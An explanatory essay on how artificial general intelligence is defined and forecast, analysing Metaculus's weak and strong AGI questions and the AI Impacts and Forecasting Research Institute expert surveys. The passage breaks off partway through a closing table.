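# Is artificial general intelligence near, and what should "general" mean in the forecast?

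## What an AGI forecast has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence at roughly the human level or above. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that. Some mean a program that could do most office work, while others would also want a machine that can cook a meal or repair a car. People who forecast AGI are therefore often forecasting different events, which is partly why their dates differ by decades.

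### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the arms races that new technology might set off. He meant systems that could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. But the phrase spread from a separate source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

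The word "general" marked a contrast with the AI of the day, such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" was an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone with a narrower project.

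Goertzel himself thought "general" was a poor fit, because every real system is better at some problems than at others and none will be totally general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, denying that general intelligence exists in people or machines. If Goertzel is right and generality comes in degrees, a forecast is still possible, but someone has to choose how general a machine must be to count as AGI. The forecast is then about when a machine will reach that threshold.

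### Shakespeare, a car and a cup of coffee

Early definitions of general machine intelligence included physical skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in LIFE magazine, quotes him as saying that it would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke ...". Many of the colleagues Darrach consulted thought this timeline too optimistic and suggested fifteen years, but all of them expected such a machine. None had been built by either date.

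Shaky, the robot in the article's title, could push a ramp against a platform, roll up it and push a block off the top. It understood about 100 words of written English. Language looked like a major obstacle in 1970, and nobody would have thought to make the forecast easier by leaving the car out of the definition.

The "coffee test" also combines conversation with physical work. People often credit it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but according to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, his original remark was that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a stranger's home. The post turned that remark into a test. A robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with its builders. It has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions,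 but nobody may help it physically.

The author defends the coffee test on economic grounds. Anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffee maker into the robot, and programming the movements for every pot, jar and cupboard in every kitchen would cost far too much. The affordable way to pass is to build a robot that learns, and a robot that can learn this chore can learn others. The author guesses that a ten-year-old would need about a week of practice in different homes. The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody would pay for enough recorded coffee-making practice to get a robot through the test with little skill at anything else.

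Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats the test as a special case of a 2005 proposal by Nils Nilsson, a leader of the Shakey robot project, to test machines on the jobs people do for a living.

Later definitions of AGI mostly dropped the requirement for physical abilities. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs while computers handled hard mathematics easily, a contrast researchers call Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That last category is usually called cognitive, remote or white-collar work, or "desk work" for short. The rest is physical work, which needs a body to move around, handle objects, or make and repair things.

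### Seven choices in a definition

Definitions of AGI differ on more than the body. A complete definition must also specify which abilities count, how well and how reliably the system must perform, at what cost, whether several systems may share the work, whether the system must be able to learn, and whether a demonstration is enough. Most published definitions leave several of these questions open.

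Human abilities can be roughly grouped into perception, language, movement and making things. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares how companies define AGI. Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. An AI that cannot tie a shoelace could meet Google's definition but would not meet the one Suleyman describes.

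Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that neither wording specifies which human to compare with. It could be an average person, a random one or the best in the world at each task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list several more explicit definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. One, from an expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, describes a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a target that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project use, has to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

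Reliability is separate from skill. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR's estimate for Anthropic's then-new Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. An employer would not accept that failure rate from a bookkeeper, and at higher success rates the model can complete only shorter tasks. Small failure rates also add up over many steps. A ten-step job in which each step has a 90% chance of success succeeds about 35% of the time if the failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

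A definition can also ignore cost. RAND describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources". A system that used $10,000 of computing for an hour of bookkeeping could qualify, even though it would be too expensive to replace any bookkeepers.

A forecast has to specify what counts as one system, which isn't obvious. Spreadsheets beat people at calculation and search engines beat them at recall, yet nobody calls either AGI. But a hundred specialised programs, with software to choose among them, might together cover most of a profession. Fletcher and Vu Khan would consider such combinations, because they care less about which model is smartest than about which mix of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence. The coffee test is stricter about this, since one robot has to coordinate everything.

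Some definitions require learning. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. He objects to scoring skill directly because developers can get a good score on a known task with enough data and tuning. A system that could do the work of every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would meet most of the definitions above and fail his.

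Finally, a forecast has to specify whether it predicts when AGI will exist or when people will use it. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people build it into products and workflows; and society changes measurably. The time between these events can vary widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

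Some definitions of AGI measure its use in money. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. That threshold is easy to check but has little to do with generality, since a narrow product could earn that much and a general one could lose money. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers a better economic test, although he prefers the term "transformative AI". He asks whether an employer would hire the AI for a job without knowing that it is an AI, and he sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by money. This test specifies the share of work and lets employers judge quality, which seems reasonable, but it does not specify whether physical jobs such as plumbing count.

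### What the forecast itself consists of

Once the forecaster has specified the event, the forecast is a spread of probability over dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2055, and keeps 15% for "never". The median is 2035, because this person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year. The quartiles are 2029 and 2055, and half of the probability lies between them. A forecaster who kept 30% for "never" would have no upper quartile, because the probability of AGI arriving by any given date could not exceed 70%.

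Readers can infer little about the near term from a median alone. If the probability in this example rises evenly between 2029 and 2035, the chance of AGI before the end of 2030 is about 29%. Another forecaster could have the same median and put that chance at 5%.

Quartiles can also describe the answers of a group of forecasters, in which case the gap between them measures how much the forecasters disagree. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). The lower quartile of their answers was 30% and the upper quartile was 81%. If every expert had answered 50%, there would have been no gap, but they would all still have been entirely unsure of the outcome.

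Many forecasts hold only under a condition, which tends to get lost when people repeat the date. The RAND analysis largely assumes that investment and technical improvement will continue along their present path. Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one also requires the probability that the condition holds and the probability of AGI if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows development, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a slowdown a one-in-five chance, the overall figure is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because an unconditional 20% chance of AGI does not help an official judge whether a given policy would change the odds.

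### The latest date decides

The choice of abilities affects the date in a way that a little arithmetic makes exact. Take a definition that requires *n* abilities, and let *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ* be the dates on which a system gains each of them at the required level. Assume that it keeps what it has gained. The system becomes general when the last ability arrives:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*)

If the definition of AGI gains another requirement, which the system meets on date *T*ₙ₊₁, the new date of generality is the later of *T*ₙ₊₁ and the old date, *T*. An extra requirement therefore either delays AGI or leaves the date unchanged. The same is true of making an existing requirement stricter, such as by requiring a higher success rate or a lower cost.

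The chance that AI will have every required ability by 2030 can be no higher than the chance that it will have the least likely one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance by 2030 is 95% for language, 90% for perception, 50% for movement and 40% for making things. The chance of all four is then at most 40%.

| Abilities required by 2030 | Chance if the abilities are independent | Highest possible chance |
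|---|---|---|
| Language and perception | about 86% | 90% |
| Language, perception and movement | about 43% | 50% |
| Language, perception, movement and making things | about 17% | 40% |

The middle column comes from multiplying the probabilities, so 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 gives 0.171. This assumes independence, meaning that news about one ability would not change the forecaster's view of the others. That is hard to believe here, because cheaper computing or a better learning method would probably help with several abilities at once. In the extreme case, every future in which machines can make things by 2030 is also one in which they can talk, see and move. The chance of all four is then 40%, which is the highest it can be however closely the abilities are linked.

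The link between abilities hardly matters for the two easy ones, but it matters a great deal for all four. Language fails to arrive in 5% of futures and perception in 10%, so at least one is missing in at most 15%, and the chance of getting both is between 85% and 90% however they are linked. For all four, a careful forecaster would estimate each ability's chance *given* the ones before it. Suppose language has a 95% chance, perception 94% given language, movement 55% given both of those, and making things 70% given the other three. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance of all four, which is twice the figure for independence and compatible with the same four individual chances.

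The rule applies only when one definition includes everything in the other. The coffee test requires working in a kitchen, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires matching the best tax lawyers. Neither definition includes the other, so logic alone cannot show which will be met sooner. The rule also does not hold for definitions that require only "most" tasks. Adding an easy task to such a definition can bring the date forward, because the machine can then fail at one of the hard tasks and still do most of the list. If any three of the four abilities in the example were enough, the chance by 2030 would be about 63%, assuming the abilities are independent.

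Forecasting platforms need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened, and "AGI" is too vague to serve as one. Question writers therefore substitute conditions that somebody can verify. Sarma and colleagues expect this to make the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to meet. They are right when the writers only remove requirements, but adding a new one, such as a particular feat of robotics, may make the date later.

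## Metaculus: a chat test, exams and a robot that builds a model car

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast future events, and it combines the predictions into a community forecast. Two of its questions, both open since 2020, have become standard references for AGI timelines. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other is about the first "general" one. On a Metaculus page stored on 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, with about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the general system, with about 1,900. Each date is a forecast of when a single system will meet four written conditions, although people often quote the dates as forecasts of AGI.

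### The conditions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier question. Its early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no "weakly" in it, and what now counts as weakly general was simply AGI. One system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, with a silver medal for text-only conversation.
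- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande dataset. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full maths section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
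- **A video game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Here it is enough that some humans can meet each condition:

- **Conversation.** The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send text, images and audio. It is adversarial, meaning that judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to expose the machine.
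- **Assembly.** Given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions, the system must put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, on its own.
- **Exams.** It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
- **Programming.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark from Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

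Both questions require a "unified" system, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car.

A public demonstration can settle either question, and so can a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system qualifies. If people dispute a claim about the weakly general system, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. For the general system, such a vote can settle the question by itself. The official date is always the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the judges decide much later.

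The wording of the harder question has changed at least once. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, includes an earlier requirement of at least 75% in every MMLU subject, in addition to a 90% average. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored the page, the MMLU condition was only the 90% average. This is slightly easier to meet, because a system can no longer fail over one subject with a faulty answer key.

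### What models have already done

Models have clearly met the MMLU condition. OpenAI reported scores above 90% for its o1 models in September 2024.

Models can score high enough on the SAT, but nobody has shown that they meet the condition as written. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in maths, around the 89th percentile and well above the required level. However, the company did not publish its training data, and data drawn from much of the public internet probably includes more than the nine SAT exams allowed. A developer could train a new model without them, but has little reason to spend the money.

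Current models would very likely pass WinoGrande and APPS, but developers have mostly moved on to harder tests and seldom report either score. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in March 2023, and a Google model fine-tuned for the task had passed 90% by 2022. APPS may also have a ceiling, because a solution counts only if it passes every test case. If more than a tenth of the problems had faulty test cases, even correct solutions would score below 90% overall.

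The Montezuma's Revenge test requires fast learning, which was the hard part for earlier game-playing programs. In 2018 an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it trained on about two billion frames, or roughly a year of continuous play. The test's limit of 100 hours is about 22 million frames. A modern model has an advantage because its training data probably includes walkthroughs of the game, but nobody appears to have published a qualifying run. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* chose "no" because of this game and the unified-system rule.

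In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that judges in five-minute Turing tests picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Nobody appears to have published a two-hour adversarial test. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest condition for the weakly general system to meet because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep pressing on it, while exam questions don't change in response to the candidate's answers. The model would also have to hide abilities that would give it away, such as solving a hard integral in seconds or speaking eighty languages. In addition, developers usually train their models to admit that they are AI.

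A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post from a group of forecasters, considers the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast because people might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass and change very little, perhaps because it cost more than human labour or because regulators kept it out of workplaces. Still, the test mattered a great deal to the expected date of the general system. In February 2025, a separate Metaculus forecast, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test*, had a median of December 2028, only 16 months before the median of April 2030 for the general system. Different groups made the two forecasts (171 people against 1,499), so the comparison is rough.

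Nobody appears to have demonstrated the remaining condition, a robot that builds the model car kit from its instructions, and robots still fail at simpler household jobs. The condition is more lenient than it looks, however, because a robot needs to succeed only once, even if its earlier attempts fail.

### How the two medians moved

Both medians once moved sharply earlier. An undated article in The Decoder gives the median for the weakly general system as January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year before. Both medians mostly moved later from early 2025 until the summer of 2026, then moved earlier again.

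| When the copy dates from | Median for "weakly general" | Median for "general" |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 14 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| About the end of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

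A stored copy of a web page may be much older than its storage date. One Metaculus copy stored in November 2025 must date from before February 2025, because it lists only 1,421 forecasters, fewer than the 1,499 listed that February, and the total does not normally fall. Its forecast of November 2031 for the general system is therefore not evidence of a sudden drop from June 2033.

### Why a forecast can slip while models improve

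The forecast date slipped even though models improved quickly throughout this period, partly for an arithmetic reason. In the copy of 31 August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the weakly general system a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose 9 January comes, no system has qualified, and a forecaster with exactly these probabilities has learned nothing else. The first 25% is now ruled out, so the new median is the date that divides the remaining 75% in half, which is the old 62.5% point. If the probability rises evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that point falls in November 2028. The median has slipped by 19 months in just over four months, though the forecaster is no more pessimistic about the technology.

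The actual median on 20 June 2026 was 23 June 2028, somewhat earlier than this calculation gives for January. The passing of time can therefore explain the whole delay in the weakly general forecast, and good news about models may have made the delay slightly shorter.

The median for the general forecast moved 27 months later between 22 February and 9 August 2025. Dates passing without a system cannot account for this shift. In the August copy, Metaculus forecasters put the 25% point at November 2027, so few of them can have expected a system by summer 2025. One possible cause is a change in who was forecasting. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, so newcomers with later dates could have shifted the median. Existing forecasters may also have started to take the robot requirement more seriously. Both explanations are conjecture.

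Forecasters' own reasons are hard to find. Metaculus lets users propose factors that would move a forecast and vote on their importance, but the votes don't explain a slip of two years. In the March 2026 copy at Longterm Wiki, a Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation had 52. Either could plausibly delay AI, but the page labels both as making it arrive earlier, probably because of a display fault. On the weakly general question, an AI enrolling at a Viennese art school had 22 votes, so some voters were joking.

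The strict wording is a better documented reason for late dates, since both the Manifold bettor and the Loebner essay point to it. It doesn't by itself explain why the dates keep getting later. Perhaps many people first forecast from the title and only later read the conditions. Old benchmarks could have had a similar effect, because each year that developers ignore WinoGrande makes a formal demonstration less likely, whatever the models can do. But this can only be part of the explanation, as developers could settle either question with a credible statement, without running every test in public.

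Delays in resolving questions may add to the doubt. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that a man who wrote many unresolved AI questions planned to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. Eighteen months later he had not done so. The official date is that of the first public description, so a late ruling shouldn't matter in principle, as long as someone eventually makes it.

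This backdating may explain why the 25% point for the weakly general system in the October 2026 copy is 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was stored. Either forecasters thought there was a fair chance that a qualifying system was already public but not yet recognized, or many had not updated their old predictions.

Between July and October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the one for general AI moved almost two years earlier. No explanations from the forecasters themselves have been found for this shift either. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. A late correction by Metaculus forecasters would fit that finding.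 The October medians may already be out of date, because they predate the shorter timelines that the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many people adopting after a new report from METR.

### Whether four feats show generality

A critic can accept every date above and still deny that the listed feats amount to general intelligence. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, the market's creator worries that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, could meet the conditions for a general system. A handful of bettors, using play money, put the chance that the conditions are too weak at 76%. The unified-system rule doesn't remove the worry, because a developer could train one neural network on exam questions, programming problems, long conversations and thousands of model kits. That network could talk about the car while building it and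 still be unable to repair a bicycle.

The best answer to this critic is the Turing test. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It*). In two hours, a judge can ask about tax law, send a photograph of a broken hinge, and teach the machine a new card game and play it, so the developer has no fixed list of tasks to prepare for. Most of the generality in the harder question therefore comes from this one test, which also rewards a machine for pretending to be human.

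The other, practical defence is that people need to be able to tell who was right. Manifold's market on weak AGI depended on agreement among industry experts. One commenter refused to bet, saying the experts were biased, and asked for something scientifically testable. Metaculus comes closer to that, though someone must still judge whether a Turing test was well designed, whether a different kit is "equivalent" to the Ferrari and whether a developer's claim is credible. But whether two model cars are equivalent is a much narrower question than what intelligence is.

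Meeting the conditions for a general system is stronger evidence about a machine's abilities than failing them. A machine that passed as human through two hours of hostile questioning and built the model car would be broadly capable by most standards. But a machine that could do all desk work would fail if it couldn't fit the model Ferrari's wheels, and so would one that could do everything except pass as human.

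The October 2026 forecasts imply a more than 75% chance of the weakly general system by the end of 2030, because its 75% point is 1 November 2029. They imply about a 51% chance of the general system by the same date. The June 2026 forecast for the general system, from a Metaculus copy, had a 25% point of March 2029 and a median of February 2033. It implied about a 36% chance by the end of 2030 if the probability rose evenly between those two dates.

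## Two expert surveys: every task, every occupation, every desk job

Two large surveys ask experts to forecast whole categories of work, rather than specific tasks like the model car and two-hour chat in the Metaculus question, so developers have no short list to train for. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI will beat good professionals at desk work alone. The panel's median date is eight years later than the AI researchers', although it should be earlier because desk work is only part of "everything". AI Impacts also gets answers half a century apart when it words nearly the same question in two ways.

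### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the fuller wording, which asks respondents to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. They are also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." "Every task" includes physical tasks, so HLMI requires robots that can do work such as plumbing a bathroom.

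The other question is about "full automation of labor", or FAOL. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Respondents get the same instructions about jury members and feasibility. The main difference is that this definition refers to occupations rather than tasks.

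The respondents are researchers who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. In 2023 it invited authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 of those it contacted (15%) took part. In December 2024 it sent invitations for the latest round to 19,874 addresses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, 2,052 people answered, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

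### From three numbers to a curve

Each respondent gives three numbers, in one of two formats that AI Impacts assigns at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent gives the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, the respondent gives the probability that it will have happened by set times, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. Both formats produce three points on a curve of probability against time. People who give probabilities for set years tend to imply later dates, although the format should make no difference. AI Impacts acknowledges this kind of sensitivity in its *FAQ* and keeps using both formats because of it.

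*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two remaining steps. Analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's three points, then aggregate the distributions. AI Impacts aggregates them by averaging the individual probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

That date need not match what a typical researcher believes. Suppose half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half were certain it would not arrive before 2100. The average probability would stay at 50% for 65 years, and a few more respondents on one side could move the headline date from one end of that period to the other.

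The real answers are less extreme than this, but they vary widely. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023 and found that the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Four rounds of answers

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
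| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the December 2024 answers. Researchers' estimate of the time until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, also gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

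The researchers put FAOL later than HLMI every time, by at least 56 years. This order is hard to justify. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL can't arrive after HLMI. It might well arrive first, because there are tasks that nobody does for a living.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so the gap could appear without any individual researcher being inconsistent. But random groups from the same population should give similar answers to equivalent questions, and chance would not produce the same large gap four times.

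Measuring the gap in years exaggerates it, because a small difference in probability can mean decades where a curve is nearly flat. The gap is still large in probability. In the 2023 answers, HLMI had a 50% chance by 2047. If the FAOL curve rose evenly from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, FAOL had about a 15% chance by 2047.

### Explanations for the gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives several possible reasons without settling on one, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 round still find the size of the gap unclear.

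One is that only the people who forecast HLMI were instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecast is conditional. This can explain only a little of the difference. For a 50% conditional chance by 2047 to become 15% without the condition, respondents would have to think a major disruption about 70% likely by then, even if any disruption ruled out HLMI completely, and few researchers can have meant that.

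Perhaps an occupation is also more than its tasks. A machine might take blood, update a chart and reassure a patient, but not get through a nurse's shift, where these tasks interrupt one another. Getting through the shift is also something a human worker does, though, so "every task" taken literally includes it. If respondents pictured only short, separate tasks, they gave a date for something easier than HLMI.

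The word "labor" may also make people think about employment. A researcher could believe that machines will be able to do a priest's job and still hesitate to call the priesthood automatable. The instruction to think about feasibility should prevent this, but respondents don't always follow instructions. This explanation is hard to test from the answers alone.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, the FAOL group forecast dates for several particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and each respondent tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Full automation arrives only when the last occupation is automated, so this exercise led respondents to consider the occupations that determine the date. Someone who only reads "every task" may think of an average task rather than the hardest.

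Another result from 2023 supports this explanation. VentureBeat reported that researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem. The HLMI date was only 24 years away. AI can't do every task before it can do one of them, but naming a hard task was apparently enough to get a later date. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about HLMI after they go through the list of occupations. If their dates moved towards the end of the century, the order of the questions would be the main cause.

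Until somebody runs that test, neither 2042 nor 2098 should be quoted alone as what AI researchers expect. The FAOL group had thought harder about the last requirement, which supports its date, but that exercise might also have made obstacles seem larger than they are. Adamczewski's choice to pool the two sets of answers seems reasonable. People usually quote only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of two contradictory dates.

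### Laundry and the Putnam exam

AI Impacts also asks about dozens of narrower milestones, and some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. Researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050.

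The experts predicted the mathematics and laundry milestones in the wrong order. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best human had scored 90. The mathematics forecast was therefore about 25 years too late. Several companies have shown robots that fold clothes, but none appears to have matched a shop employee's speed on ordinary garments, so the laundry forecast was at least four years too early.

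By 2023 researchers were more cautious about some physical work, putting the wiring of a new house more than ten years away. They were still cautious about mathematics, and expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals. They expected software milestones sooner, giving AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents could very probably do this well before then.

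These errors complicate the common argument that experts' AGI dates must be too late because experts keep underestimating AI. The inference is fair for desk work, but HLMI also requires physical tasks such as laundry and wiring, and researchers were too optimistic about the one clear physical example. If physical skills arrive last, correcting the mathematics forecasts wouldn't make the HLMI date any earlier. One chore is weak evidence of a general bias about robots, but it is enough to make simply moving the HLMI date earlier risky.

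### A panel that forecasts desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out the physical part of the problem. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which is made up of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and forecasters with strong records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the panel's monthly surveys are meant to track what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on AGI.

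The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is stricter than most because the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one is enough to fail. It is looser in that the AI has to outperform the professional on only 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks within each occupation. A system that could not do the hardest tenth of a tax lawyer's work could still pass. The comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the bar does not rise as people use AI to get better at their jobs.

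The system must also be on sale, so a model that a company keeps for its own use does not count. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, the AI could cost $300 an hour and still qualify, whereas under HLMI it would have to cost less than $60. A footnote in the same post defines the target more loosely, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The detailed definition is the better one to quote with the results, because top performance is not the same bar as the 90th percentile.

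Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which is not the same as the probability of AGI itself. They also forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it does so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both median years are far later than the AI Futures Project's dates.

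Asking about expert agreement lets the Forecasting Research Institute settle a question that has no objective measure, but experts might agree years too late or be too easily impressed. The institute has already had trouble explaining results of this type. In an earlier survey, experts estimated what share of panelists would say that "rapid" AI progress best described the world of 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% while giving it no chance of being the majority view. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The AGI result is easier to interpret because panelists gave an actual probability, though it is still the probability of a majority opinion.

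### Removing the condition

The LEAP dates are conditional on agreement before 2100. To get a rough overall probability, multiply each one by 80%:

| By | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
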